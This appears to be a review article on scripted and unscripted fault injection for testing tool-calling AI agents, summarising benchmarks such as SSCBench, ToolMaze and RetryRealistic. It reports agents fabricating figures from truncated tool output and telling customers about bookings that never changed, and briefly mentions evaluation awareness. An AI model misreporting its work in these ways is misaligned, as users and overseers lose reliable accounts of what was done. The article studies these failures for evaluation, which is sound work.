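# Scripted and unscripted fault injection in the evaluation of AI agents

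## What makes an injected fault scripted or unscripted

Fault injection means deliberately introducing a fault into a system, or into something the system depends on, to see how the system responds. Engineers developed it for computers and networks, and researchers now apply it to AI agents, which are language models or other AI systems that pursue a task over many steps by calling outside programs (tools) and reading what those programs return. For example, a tester might make a search tool time out or give the agent last week's prices. A fault is scripted if the tester fixes its type, location and timing in advance. "Unscripted" is a looser term that covers faults chosen at random, faults that an independent tester keeps secret, and failures that nobody injected.

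Evaluators usually inject faults because waiting for them to occur takes too long. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of communication faults between cooperating agents, notes that many such faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too unsafe to reproduce by watching a live deployment. Injection produces them on demand, but the injected faults may not resemble those that occur in deployment.

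Fault injection comes from dependability testing, the branch of computer engineering concerned with whether trust in a system is justified. *Fault Injection Techniques and Tools* (Hsueh, Tsai and Iyer, 1997) surveys early methods, which included forcing false signals onto the pins of chips, bombarding processors with heavy ions and corrupting memory from software. Web companies later began injecting faults into running services. Amazon created GameDay, a programme of exercises that inject major failures into critical systems, in the early 2000s, according to a discussion in *Communications of the ACM*. Google's reliability engineers founded their Disaster Recovery Testing programme, DiRT, in 2006, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. Netflix built Chaos Monkey, a program that switches off randomly chosen virtual machines. Drawing on this work, *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues,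 2017) defines the discipline of chaos engineering as experimenting on a distributed system to build confidence that it can withstand turbulent conditions in production.

### Where the fault goes in

*ChaosLLM* (Iannillo, 2025) describes how a tool-calling agent works in a loop. The model chooses a tool and writes its inputs. The surrounding program runs the tool and returns the output to the model, which chooses again. The loop ends when the model gives an answer instead of another call.

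Suppose an airline runs such an agent, and a customer asks it to move a flight to another day. The agent looks up the reservation and calls the update tool with the new flight. The tool returns a success message but leaves the database unchanged, so the reservation still shows the old date. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) formalises this fault and builds it into a benchmark.

Nobody has to break the airline's database to produce it. A piece of software sits between the agent and its tools, and every call passes through. In ChaosLLM this layer is a thin wrapper around the line of code that runs the tool, and neither the agent nor the tool needs any change. *AgentCheck* (2026) puts its layer in the same position and injects faults by changing the response that a tool call returns. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, divide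 the layer's work into four stages:

1. Observe: the layer reads the tool's name, the arguments and the context of the call.
2. Decide: it selects a fault, or none, according to the tester's settings.
3. Act: it forwards the call and perhaps alters the reply, or it never forwards the call at all.
4. Record: it writes what it did to a log, which the analyst later compares with the agent's behaviour.

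Their version is built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. The layer sits between the agent and the tool server, and each interacts with it as if it were the other.

The layer's reliance on the real tool depends on the fault. The layer can return a made-up error message or hang forever without contacting the tool, but to corrupt a value it first needs the tool's real reply. The booking fault is more complicated. The layer has to block the write and return a false confirmation, while leaving the tool's usual checks running so that invalid requests are still refused.

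### Faults, failures and persistence

Dependability engineers distinguish between faults and failures, words that mean much the same in ordinary speech. The standard definitions come from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may later lead to a failure, and a fault is the actual or supposed cause of an error. When a component fails, its failure is an external fault for whatever depends on it.

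In the booking example, the update tool fails when it reports a change it has not made. For the agent, that failure is an external fault. It puts a false statement into the text the agent works from, which is an error but has not yet caused any harm. If the agent reads the reservation back, finds the old date and fixes it, no failure follows. If it tells the customer that the flight has changed, the agent has failed too, and the customer may go to the airport on the wrong day.

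Fault adoption means acting on or repeating the false information that a fault supplied, as when the agent tells the customer about the change. Recovery means reaching the correct end state after a fault, though studies differ in how they score it. Both can occur in one run if the agent announces the change, then checks, apologises and corrects the error.

The booking fault is also a silent fault, because it returns a well-formed but wrong result with no error signal. Other silent faults return stale or incomplete results. An explicit fault produces a signal, such as an error message or a timeout. Ordinary program code can catch an error message and retry the call, but a silent fault can be detected only from the content of the result. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) therefore tests plausible but wrong outputs separately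 from timeouts, malformed replies and other detectable faults. Avižienis and colleagues make nearly the same distinction between signalled and unsignalled failures, but they use "silent failure" for a component that delivers nothing at all. A hanging tool is silent in their sense, but for an agent it becomes an explicit fault once a timeout ends the call.

Faults also differ in persistence, or how long they last. A transient fault clears by itself, an intermittent one comes and goes, and a permanent one stays until somebody repairs it. The same booking fault calls for different behaviour in each case. If the tool loses only one update, the agent can check the reservation and try again. If it loses every update, each retry returns a success message but leaves the reservation unchanged, so the agent should stop and pass the customer to a human. If it loses updates intermittently, one successful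 retry is little evidence that the next booking will work. Iannillo's faults in ChaosLLM all last for the whole run, which the paper lists as a limitation because transient faults interact with an agent's retry policy in ways that persistent ones cannot expose.

### What sets the fault off

A fault's trigger is the condition that causes it to be injected. Hsueh and colleagues distinguish time-based triggers from event-based ones. A timer is the simplest to build, but its effects are unpredictable because the program could be doing anything when it expires. Xception, one of the tools they survey, injects a fault when the processor accesses a chosen memory address, which they say makes its experiments reproducible. Timers are even less suitable for agents, because a model's response time varies. Thirty seconds in, one run of the booking agent may be searching for flights while another is taking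 payment.

Tests of agents therefore tie the fault to something in the run:

- Call number. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, specify which task input and which call in the sequence should set the fault off.
- Named tool or request. He and colleagues match the booking fault to one particular request by its reservation, flight changes, cabin and payment method.
- State reached. The rules in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) can depend on the phase of the work, the agent that is acting or the channel that carries a message.
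- Chance. The injector in *ReliabilityBench* (2026) draws a random number at each tool call and uses it to select a fault from a profile, or no fault.

A script that triggers a fault by call number can test different things in different runs. Suppose it suppresses the write on the third call. In one run, the third call is the update, and the fault takes effect. In another, the agent looks up the customer's profile first, so the third call is a search and there is no write to suppress. Triggering the fault on a matching request avoids this, but the trigger then works for only one task.

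*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators* injects faults at random, with the same probability at every eligible tool step, so longer tasks are more likely to include at least one fault. If that probability is λ and the draws are independent, a task with n eligible steps includes at least one fault with probability 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. At λ = 0.1, that is 27% for three steps and 65% for ten. On the same task, an agent that makes many calls will on average encounter more faults than one that makes few, and this may account for part of any gap between their scores.

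### Four properties that people run together

When people call a fault scripted, they may mean that the tester fixed it in advance, that anyone can repeat it, that the developers know about it, or that the agent expects it. At least the first three are usually true together in a public benchmark with a fixed list of faults, which is probably why the word has come to stand for all four. But a fault can easily have some of these properties without the others.

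Seeded faults are repeatable even though nobody chose them individually. A random number generator starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed gives the same sequence of numbers. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators* derives the seed for each potential fault from the task, the step, the fault intensity and a few other values, so a run can be repeated while different tasks get different patterns of faults. If a fault lands on a particular step, such as a booking update, no tester chose that step and nothing in the agent's instructions points to it. Anyone with the seed can try to reproduce the fault, but the seed alone may not be enough. Iannillo and colleagues describe their own injection decisions as fixed only given both the seed and the agent's history of tool calls, so one extra call early in the run can change every later random number.

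A fixed plan can also be kept secret. Google's DiRT is an annual, companywide event, as Communications of the ACM's *Weathering the Unexpected* explains, so it must be planned. But the blog Everything Sysadmin, in *Weathering the Unexpected by Kripa Krishnan, Google* (2012), describes systems going down "with little or no notice". Similarly, an independent tester can write a fixed script for an AI agent and withhold it until the test, so that the developers have no chance to tune the agent for it.

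Chaos Monkey is close to the reverse case. Ariel Tseitlin of Netflix wrote in ACM Queue in 2013 that it "rolls the dice" every hour, so nobody could predict which machine would fail next, but everybody knew what kind of fault to expect. According to Basiri and colleagues, the program ran only in normal working hours, when engineers could respond quickly, and was meant to make them design services that survive the loss of a machine, which they came to do routinely. Chaos engineering does not always involve chance. *What I have learned doing chaos at Netflix* (Hochstein, 2018) describes a later system whose failures are "scoped, not random", such as failing the calls between two named services for a single account.

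Whether the agent expects a fault is the property most easily misjudged, because it does not follow from how often the tester has used the script. People who repeat a drill learn to expect it, but a model carries nothing over between runs if its weights stay the same and each run starts with an empty context. The model may still expect a fault if it was trained on similar ones, if the prompt warns that tools may be unreliable, or if a fault has already occurred in the same run. It may also recognize or suspect that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness.

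| Kind of fault | Fixed in advance? | Repeatable? | Known to the developers? | Expected by the agent? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scripted (scheduled by the tester) | Yes | Yes, if the run reaches the trigger | Usually | Only if training, prompt or earlier steps give it away |
| Random (drawn from the tester's list) | The list, not the draw | With the seed and the same calls | Often the list, rarely the draw | Perhaps the kind, hardly the moment |
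| Hidden (kept back by an independent tester) | Usually | Yes, but secret only until disclosure | No, until the test | No, unless it suspects a test |
| Natural (nobody injects it) | No | Sometimes | Sometimes the kind | Sometimes the kind |

Natural failures vary in how repeatable they are. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault solid if engineers can reproduce its activation at will, and elusive if its activation depends on some rare combination of internal state and outside requests. Most of the faults that remain in large, complex software are elusive. If the airline's password for its payment provider expires, every payment fails and anyone can reproduce the problem in a minute. If the update tool loses a change only when two people edit the same reservation within the same second, the fault could go unnoticed for months.

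### Did the fault cause it, and would it happen with other faults?

Suppose a test ends with the booking agent telling the customer that the flight has changed. Evaluators need to establish whether the injected fault caused that behaviour (internal validity) and whether the finding would hold for faults that nobody put on the list (external validity).

Testers establish cause by comparing the faulty run with a clean run, in which the agent does the same task with no injected fault. Zhang and colleagues collect a clean run for every input. They also serve all their agents from one locally hosted model and turn off its random choice of words, so that differences between the paired runs can be attributed to the fault. Netflix makes similar comparisons between groups of users. In an example from Basiri and colleagues, requests to a non-critical service fail for one small group and work for a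 control group, and the engineers compare how many videos each group starts per second. Iannillo and colleagues add a condition in which the injection layer is present but alters nothing, to rule out the layer itself as the cause. Where the agent's output varies from run to run, one pair of runs is weak evidence. If the booking agent sometimes announces changes it never made even in clean runs, the tester needs many clean runs and many faulty ones.

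It is also useful to check that the fault reached the agent. In ChaosLLM, some agents answered correctly although one of their tools was set to hang. The traces showed that the agent never called the blocked tool in any of these runs, so there was no recovery to measure. Even when a fault fires, normal variation can hide its effect. When Zhang and colleagues delayed tool calls by about 15 seconds, the median call took 15.0 seconds longer than in the clean run. But the same delay on requests between agents changed the measured time by anything from −3 to +26 seconds, because the time the receiving agent takes to do its own work varies so much.

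None of this helps with transfer, the degree to which a result or skill obtained under one set of faults holds under others, especially those in deployment. Hsueh and colleagues conceded in 1997 that fault injection is suited only to studying emulated faults, and Tseitlin accepted that nobody can induce every possible failure. Avižienis and colleagues say that fault tolerance falls short partly because the faults designers assume differ from those that occur in operation. *On Fault Representativeness of Software Fault Injection* (Natella and Cotroneo, 2013) treats this mismatch as a problem of choosing which faults to inject, and filters out those that do not represent the faults left in finished software. The trigger also matters. *Representativeness Analysis of Injected Software Faults in Complex Software* (Natella, Cotroneo and colleagues, 2010) points out that real software faults escape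 testing because they have non-trivial activation conditions. A rule such as "fire on the third call" is much simpler than those conditions.

Some old evidence from hardware suggests that the choice of injection method changes what a test exercises. Researchers injected faults into MARS, a fault-tolerant computer architecture developed at the Technical University of Vienna, through the pins of its chips, with heavy ions and with electromagnetic interference. Pin-level injection gives the tester good control over when and where a fault occurs. Heavy ions and electromagnetic fields mimic natural disturbances, but the tester cannot time them exactly. Hsueh and colleagues report that the methods produced different types of errors. Pin-level injection was better at exercising error detection outside the processor, while the two less controllable methods were better at exercising detection in the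 software. This is one machine from the 1990s and no guide to how a language model behaves, but a team that had used only the most controllable method would have learned less about its software defences. Drills for people have a similar gap. Kitchen Soap (2011), a blog on web operations, observed that GameDay exercises do not really reproduce the mental load on engineers trying to make sense of a real outage.

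Two booking agents can pass the scripted test with equal scores for different reasons. One reads every record back after changing it, which would also catch a lost seat assignment or a refund that never went through. The other follows a rule that its developers wrote after seeing the benchmark, and the rule covers only the update tool. To tell the agents apart, a tester needs a fault that the second agent's developers did not prepare for.

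## Experiments that place one known fault at a set point

A tester has the most control when each run contains a single fault of a known type at a point chosen in advance. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran 1,920 trials of this kind, using explicit ("loud") and silent ("quiet") faults. Kraishan drew 24 tasks with a fixed seed from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a public benchmark of tool use, and froze the set before the first trial. The benchmark's multi-step tasks run on small simulated services, such as a file system, a trading interface and a travel-booking system, and the tester can read the state of each service directly.

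Each trial was either a clean run or contained one of four faults:

- Timeout. The call returns a timeout error.
- Missing tool. A tool disappears from the agent's list, and a call to it returns a message that it is unavailable.
- Schema drift. The tool rejects the call because of an unknown argument, as if its developers had renamed a parameter.
- Silent corruption. The call succeeds but the content is wrong. A number is off by 20 to 60%, a list lacks an item, or a field holds something else.

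The fault fired once, on the first suitable call at or after step T/2 (rounded down), where T is the number of messages the user sends during the task. Tasks usually need more calls than messages, so most faults came early. The median fault fired at step 3, while the median reference solution has 7 calls.

The experiment tested six models in three pairs, each made up of an ordinary model and a "reasoning" counterpart that works through a problem in text before it acts. The pairs were Claude Haiku 4.5 without and with this reasoning, DeepSeek's V3 and R1, and two versions of Qwen3. Each model attempted every task twice in each of the five conditions. The Claude pair then repeated all the runs with an extra line in the prompt.

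### Which faults the agents noticed

To measure detection, Kraishan had another language model read the tool call, its result and what the agent wrote next. This judge decided whether the agent had treated the result as a problem, without knowing whether the trial contained a fault. It agreed with a human coder on 86% of the 92 trials that both labelled.

Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit fault and in 58.8% of trials with silent corruption. The rates for the three explicit faults were within half a percentage point of one another, although these faults call for quite different responses. Timeouts and silent corruption occurred at the same median step, so timing is unlikely to explain the gap.

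Agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of clean trials, where the call had worked, so some apparent detections of silent corruption are probably false alarms that coincided with a real fault. If agents raise false alarms at that rate regardless of the fault, the share d of silent faults that they really detect satisfies d + (1 − d) × 0.268 = 0.588, which gives d ≈ 44%. The same correction lowers the detection rate for explicit faults from 91% to 88%. The assumption is crude, but it implies that the true gap between explicit and silent faults is wider than the raw one.

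Some clean runs contained errors that nobody had injected, such as authentication failures and messages about an account balance. Agents acknowledged 90% of these, almost the same rate as for injected explicit faults. At least for error messages, whether a tester planted the error seems to have little effect on how often agents acknowledge it.

The extra prompt line told agents to check briefly, after every tool call, whether the result was what they expected, but it had no measurable effect. Detection rose by 0.6 points for the ordinary Claude model and 2.5 points for its reasoning counterpart, both well within chance, and detection of silent corruption went from 60.6% to 59.6%. The test covered only one sentence on one pair of models, so it doesn't show that warnings in general are useless.

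### The noise floor

Kraishan counted an agent as recovered if every field in the final state of the simulated services matched the state that the same model had reached on a clean run of the same task. This avoids attributing a failure to the fault when the model could not have done the task anyway. However, it treats one clean run as the correct answer, even though clean runs differ. A booking agent might choose the 9:00 flight in the clean run and the 9:40 in the run with the fault, and it would be scored as not having recovered even if both flights were acceptable to the customer.

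Kraishan therefore compared clean runs with each other. Two clean runs of the same model and task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, ranging from 41.7% for three of the models to 84.4% for the ordinary Claude model. This agreement rate sets a noise floor, the amount of apparent damage a test will show even without an injected fault.

| Condition | Ended in the clean run's state | Extra tool calls |
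| --- | --- | --- |
| No fault | 63.3% | 0.01 |
| Silent corruption | 60.4% | 0.56 |
| Timeout | 59.6% | 0.53 |
| Schema drift | 59.2% | 1.85 |
| Missing tool | 39.9% | 1.47 |

The timeout result differs from the first row by under 4 points, and only the missing tool clearly lowers recovery. Without the first row for comparison, a reader might conclude that a timeout derails 40% of runs.

Suppose, as a simplification, that an agent reaches its usual end state with probability q on a clean run, and that every other ending is unique. Two clean runs then match with probability q², so 63.3% agreement implies q ≈ 0.80. If a fault lowers the chance of the usual ending to r, a faulted run matches a clean one with probability q × r. On these figures, a missing tool lowers the chance of the usual ending from 80% to about 50%, and a timeout lowers it to about 75%. Real tasks and AI models vary, but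 this calculation shows why 60% agreement can mean that a fault had almost no effect.

A difference within the noise does not show that the fault was harmless. The 95% confidence interval around the 63.3% runs from 53 to 73% because the experiment used only 24 tasks, so a real loss of several points could easily go undetected. Schema drift seems to have made the agents less efficient, since they needed almost two more calls than usual to finish, even though their results were about the same.

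Agent runs show similar variation even when no fault is injected. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents, repeating each setup ten times. The best and worst single-run scores for the same setup differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero did not remove the variation. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text. In a fault test, a run with an injected fault and the matching run without one may therefore already be doing different things when the fault occurs.

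*Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) points out that two web-agent runs can have nearly identical overall success rates but different outcomes on a meaningful share of individual tasks. These differences can affect the results of a fault test that pairs runs task by task.

The size of the noise floor depends on the setup. In *ContractBench* (2026), a benchmark whose tasks involve expiry times and rate limits, 86.6% of 733 model–task pairs gave the same result on every run, and most of the rest involved a few timing-sensitive tasks. ContractBench runs on a virtual clock, whereas Kraishan sampled at a temperature of 1 and required every field of the final state to match. Testers therefore have to measure the noise floor of their own setup with repeated clean runs. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026), which flips random bits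 in a model's weights, uses 8 to 13 clean runs per task alongside 15 to 25 faulted ones.

### When the tool returns something plausible

Silent corruption barely changed Kraishan's recovery score, although agents missed it 41% of the time. The injector changed what the agent read but not the services themselves. A booking agent that reads a wrong fare might still book the right flight but quote the customer the wrong price, and a comparison of end states would count that as a recovery.

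Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, graded the agents' final answers instead. Their testbed, RetryRealistic, gives agents real files, real databases, a local web server and a restricted command line. Each of its 30 tasks has a known correct answer and another way to reach it if one tool fails. The fault occurs on the first call that matches a named tool and part of its arguments. Some of the nine fault types clear on half of all retries, and the others never clear. Four agents produced 2,100 faulted runs, and a separate model classified each final answer as correct, fabricated (a wrong or unsupported value stated as fact) or an honest failure.

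| Agent | Correct | Honest failure | Fabricated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 55.2% | 25.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 48.4% | 18.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 18.1% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 26.9% | 5.5% |

These rates cover only the faulted runs, without a comparison to clean runs, so Llama-3.1-8B's 18.9% may reflect the difficulty of the tasks as much as the faults. Comparing the two strongest agents is more useful. They recover almost equally often, but Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricates more than three times as often as DeepSeek-V4, a difference that a single success rate would not show.

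The worst fault was a truncated result, which led to fabrication in 38.3% of runs. In one example, an agent received only half of the rows, added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the correct figure was $48,750. A refused permission led to fabrication in 15.3% of runs and to honest failure in 78.1%.

Truncated results and refused permissions differ in more than their visibility, so Kaynar and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment. They kept the tool, the timing and the persistence of the fault the same and varied only the content of the reply. Partial data led to fabrication in 35.2% of runs, a valid but empty result in 19.8%, and a denial, which stated that the data was unavailable, in 16.0%. This is probably the best causal evidence that the content of a faulty reply matters. The effect was much smaller for Llama-3.1-8B, which fabricated in 37% of runs with partial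 data and 33% with a denial.

Kaynar and colleagues also say that the fault type determines how an agent fails more than the model does. This is true of their data, but both effects are small. Fault type accounts for about 6% of the variance in fabrication and the model for about 4%, while most of the rest comes from the task, chance and other factors.

The evidence on whether more reasoning helps is less clear. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped their agents from reasoning step by step, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% while correct answers stayed level. But Kraishan's reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their non-reasoning counterparts. The reasoning models changed their next action more often and recovered about equally often. Differences in measurement may explain part of the conflict. Kraishan's judge went by what the agent wrote, so an agent that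 noticed a fault without mentioning it was counted as having missed it.

In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) varied a fault's visibility and its persistence separately. Their benchmark, ToolMaze, has 400 tasks built from 270 simulated tools. Each task has a clean version and four faulty ones (explicit or silent, transient or permanent), for 2,000 test cases in total. The faulty reply is fixed for each case, so every model that meets the fault receives the same text. The tasks also vary in how many alternative routes they offer. Zhu and colleagues count an agent as having recovered if, after meeting the fault, it retries a transient one, finds another route, or stops and reports that the task is impossible.

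Averaged over nine models, the recovery rate was 81.4% for explicit transient faults and 27.7% for silent ones. For permanent faults, the rates were 38.1% and 17.6%. The average gap between explicit and silent faults is 37 points, and it is smaller for permanent faults partly because recovery from explicit ones was already poor. In these runs, the prompt warned the agents that tools might fail. Unwarned agents did worse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of clean tasks, 49% with a transient explicit fault and under 6% with a transient silent one.

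Zhu and colleagues instructed the model that wrote ToolMaze's silent faults to make them detectable by common sense, so the faults include impossible dates, negative prices and confirmed bookings without a booking number. Low scores on such blatant errors are worrying, but we can infer little from them about whether agents would notice a fare that is wrong by 5%.

*OCCUBENCH* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives up some control over faults to cover a wider range of work. Its 382 tasks span 100 kinds of professional work, from emergency triage to customs processing, and a language model simulates the tools. Hu and colleagues inject faults by adding instructions to this simulator, without fixing the exact moments at which the faults occur. By default, each run has two fault events rather than one, and each event affects two consecutive calls. Nine models completed an average of 67.5% of tasks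 in clean runs, 62.6% with explicit faults, 53.4% with silent faults and 54.4% with a mixture.

Hu and colleagues conclude that silent faults are harder than the mixture. The evidence is weak, because the average scores differ by one point and five of the nine models did worse on the mixture. The evidence that silent faults are harder than explicit ones is much stronger, because all nine models scored lower on the silent ones.

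In one of their examples, an agent had to judge whether a building with 15 flats earned enough to cover its debt, but the tool returned records for only two. Claude Opus 4.6 noticed the missing records and called the tool again. Kimi K2.5 also called the tool again, received another truncated reply, and assumed that the other 13 flats were like the first two. It reported that income covered the debt 1.72 times, above the required 1.20, when the true figure was 1.19.

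A simulated environment can also introduce faults it was not instructed to produce. When Hu and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as the simulator, it invented empty hospital rooms and left a qualified engineer off a staff list. Eight agents averaged 29.3% on tasks meant to be free of faults, down from 67.9% with the default simulator. Some failures in such a test may therefore come from unplanned errors in the test itself.

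### Holding every response constant except one

*AgentCheck* matches its clean and faulty runs more closely than the other tests do. It first runs the agent on its real tools and stores every response, indexed by tool, arguments and call number. It then runs the agent again on the same task, answering its calls with the stored responses but altering one of them. In an optional third run, the developer adds a possible fix and *AgentCheck* injects the same fault at the same call.

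In an ordinary paired test, a search tool might return different flights in the two runs, and that alone might change the agent's behavior. Replay removes this source of variation, but only for calls the agent also made in the clean run. If the agent reacts to the fault by making a new call, the store has no recorded response and the call goes to the live tool. The model's randomness also remains. A repeat of 36 scenarios at temperature zero gave identical verdicts, but the paper's two sets of results for the same unmodified Llama agent differ by a case or two on several faults. For instance, when the tool answered a different question from the one asked, the agent passed 1 of 10 cases in one set and 3 of 10 in the other.

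The test suite has 120 scenarios, ten for each of 12 fault types, and each fault type has its own rule for passing. The best of five agent setups passed 105 scenarios and the weakest passed 77. Together, the five setups passed 92% of cases with tool-execution faults such as timeouts and refused permissions, but 47.5% of cases with stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data. When asked for India's current population, three of the five setups used a planted figure from the 2011 census, although the planted reply included the year.

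All five test suites point in the same direction:

| Study | What counts as success | Explicit faults | Silent faults |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kraishan | Treating the result as a problem | 91.3% | 58.8% |
| Kaynar and colleagues | Correct answer, only the reply varied | 60.5% (data unavailable) | 42.0% (partial data) |
| Zhu and colleagues | Valid recovery from a transient fault, after a warning | 81.4% | 27.7% |
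| Hu and colleagues | Completing the task | 62.6% | 53.4% |
| *AgentCheck* | Passing the rule for that fault | 92.0% | 47.5% |

The direction of the gap between error messages and silent faults seems solid, since it holds across very different tasks, models and scoring rules. The size is less certain, because testers can make the gap almost any size by making the false values more or less absurd. Error messages are much the same everywhere, but testers have to decide how wrong a silent fault should be and whether the agent could possibly detect it.

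### Faults that never fire

As in ChaosLLM, some faults had no effect because the agent never called the affected tool. Kraishan's timeouts and silent corruption fired in nearly every trial, but the missing tool fired in only 71% and schema drift in 74%. Kraishan excluded the 226 trials in which the fault never fired, which makes sense for measuring how agents respond to a fault. But the remaining trials include only runs in which the agent chose to call the affected tool, while the clean baseline includes all runs. This difference could explain some of the drop in recovery for the missing tool.

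Kaynar and colleagues, by contrast, kept all their runs, including 118 in which the fault never fired. In another 84 runs, the truncation fault fired but had nothing to truncate, for example because the reply had only one row. Keeping these runs preserves a fair comparison between conditions but probably understates the effect of a truncated reply.

When several tools could do the same job, Zhu and colleagues injected the fault into whichever one the agent called first. This way, an agent can't avoid the fault by luck, and all agents are more likely to face the same obstacle.

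### What one scripted fault can establish

With enough clean runs for comparison, this design can show that a fault caused a change in behaviour, which few other methods can do. When a booking agent misleads a customer in real use, the developer usually can't rerun the same interaction with a working tool to see what would have happened.

Placing one known fault at a set point also supports comparisons between agents, but an identical fault does not guarantee an identical test, because an agent's later calls may or may not reveal the truth. He and colleagues observe that two runs can share the same fault and outcome although the agents had different information when they acted. The rules of the test can also affect results more than the choice of agent does. RetryRealistic normally stops agents from repairing file permissions. When Kaynar and colleagues lifted that restriction, DeepSeek-V4's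 rate of correct answers on refused-permission tasks rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while Llama-3.1-8B's rose from zero to 4.2%.

Scripts are most useful for regression testing, which checks that an old problem has not come back after a change, because a developer can run the same fault before and after every change to the agent. In AgentCheck's experiments with Llama, a wrapper that automatically retries failed calls raised the pass count for timeouts from 3 to 10 out of 10, and it did the same for refused permissions. The permissions result is unlikely to carry over to deployment, where repeating a request rarely earns a permission that the agent lacks. Retrying probably worked in the test because the script refused only one numbered call and let the next one through. The wrapper did not help with stale data. According to the paper, a confirmed fix covers one fault in one scenario and does not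 certify general robustness.

The models in these tests are no longer the strongest available. The most recent agents tested were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all in ToolMaze. Hu and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 under faults, and the other studies relied mostly on smaller or older models. Kaynar and colleagues used the newer Claude Opus 5.5, but only to grade answers. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, which it describes as better than its predecessors at filling routine gaps from context and asking questions when the answer could change the outcome. That claim is about handling unclear instructions, and an agent that does this well could still trust a truncated table.

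The exact percentages are therefore probably out of date, but stronger models may not have closed the gap. Across six open-weight models in ToolMaze, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a 17.9-point increase in clean-task success but only a 4.9-point increase in recovery. Gemini 3.1 Pro recovered from 55% of transient silent faults after a warning, far more than the weakest models, but from only 8% without one.

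The design covers a narrow range of fault types and timings, and using a newer model would not change that. Kraishan tested four types of fault, and AgentCheck tested twelve. In Kraishan's trials, 42% of the faults occurred at the first or second step, so the results give little evidence of how an agent responds when a tool breaks on the last call, after the agent has already charged the customer's card.

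Experiments with one fault per run also can't measure what happens when faults accumulate. Hu and colleagues varied the number of fault events in their mixed condition. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 71.5% of tasks both with no injected faults and with one fault event, but 63.9% with two and 60.2% with four.

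## Experiments on when a fault strikes and how long it lasts

A script can fix the moment at which a fault reaches an agent, but not whether the agent sees contradicting evidence before it acts on the false information. He and colleagues measured how often it does. Their benchmark, SSCBench, runs on τ-bench, a public test in which agents serve simulated retail and airline customers, and it contains four types of silent fault:

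- Suppressed update. This is the booking fault, in which the tool confirms a change it never made.
- Return date. The reservation shows a return flight dated before the outbound one.
- Payment source. The record gives the wrong category for a payment method but keeps its correct identifier.
- Item option. An order lists a different option, such as another size, from the one the customer bought.

He and colleagues selected 30 cases of each type and recorded 1,191 runs with a fault. The five agents used two DeepSeek models, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The benchmark included a case only if the agent could discover the truth through legitimate calls before it had to use the false fact. Each agent also had to solve the clean version of a case before facing the faulty one. Failures are therefore unlikely to be due to undetectable faults or tasks beyond the agent's abilities.

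### Before use, after use or never

The analysis depends on three moments in a run:

- T_F is the step at which the agent receives the false information.
- T_E is the earliest step by which the agent has seen enough valid evidence to contradict it. If that never happens, T_E = ∞.
- T_S is the first step after T_F at which one of the agent's messages or tool calls depends on the affected fact.

Evidence is valid only if it comes from a source at least as authoritative as the faulty one, concerns the same item and request, and is free of the injected change. A related record may not be enough. For example, a product page that lists every size on sale contradicts a wrong size in an order only once the agent knows which variant the customer bought. T_S counts both correct and mistaken uses of the fact, so that runs that adopted the fault and runs that didn't have the same reference point.

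Each run falls into one of three conditions, depending on the order of these moments: evidence before use (T_E < T_S), evidence after use (T_S < T_E < ∞) or no evidence (T_E = ∞).

Suppose the booking agent receives the false confirmation at step 7. In one run, it reads the reservation back at step 9, sees the old date and writes to the customer at step 10, so T_E = 9 and T_S = 10. In a second run, it announces the change at step 8 and reads the reservation at step 10. In a third, it announces the change at step 8 and ends the conversation without reading the reservation. All three runs use the same script and false message, but the first tests whether the agent trusts a record over a confirmation, while the third tests whether it checks the record at all.

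He and colleagues ran the suppressed update 141 times in their main analysis, and the agents adopted the false success in 101 of those runs. Adding up the results for the five agents gives the following split:

| When contradicting evidence arrived | Runs | Adopted the false success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before first use | 57 | 17 |
| After first use | 27 | 27 |
| Never | 57 | 57 |

Agents adopted the fault in 72% of runs overall. This rate overstates how often they ignored evidence, because in most of those runs they first used the false fact before any evidence against it had appeared. When the evidence came in time, they adopted the fault in 30% of runs.

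The problem is worse for individual agents. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra both adopted the fault in every run. DeepSeek V4 Pro saw the evidence in none of its 30 runs, so its adoption rate doesn't show how it handles a contradiction. GPT-5.6 Terra saw the evidence in time in 2 of 25 runs and too late in 20. GPT-5.6 Luna had the evidence before use in all 29 of its runs and adopted the fault once.

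An agent that never checks still misleads the customer, so the 72% does measure bad behavior. A developer could probably help an agent like DeepSeek V4 Pro by adding an automatic read-back after every write, but this would do little for an agent that sees the old date and announces the change anyway.

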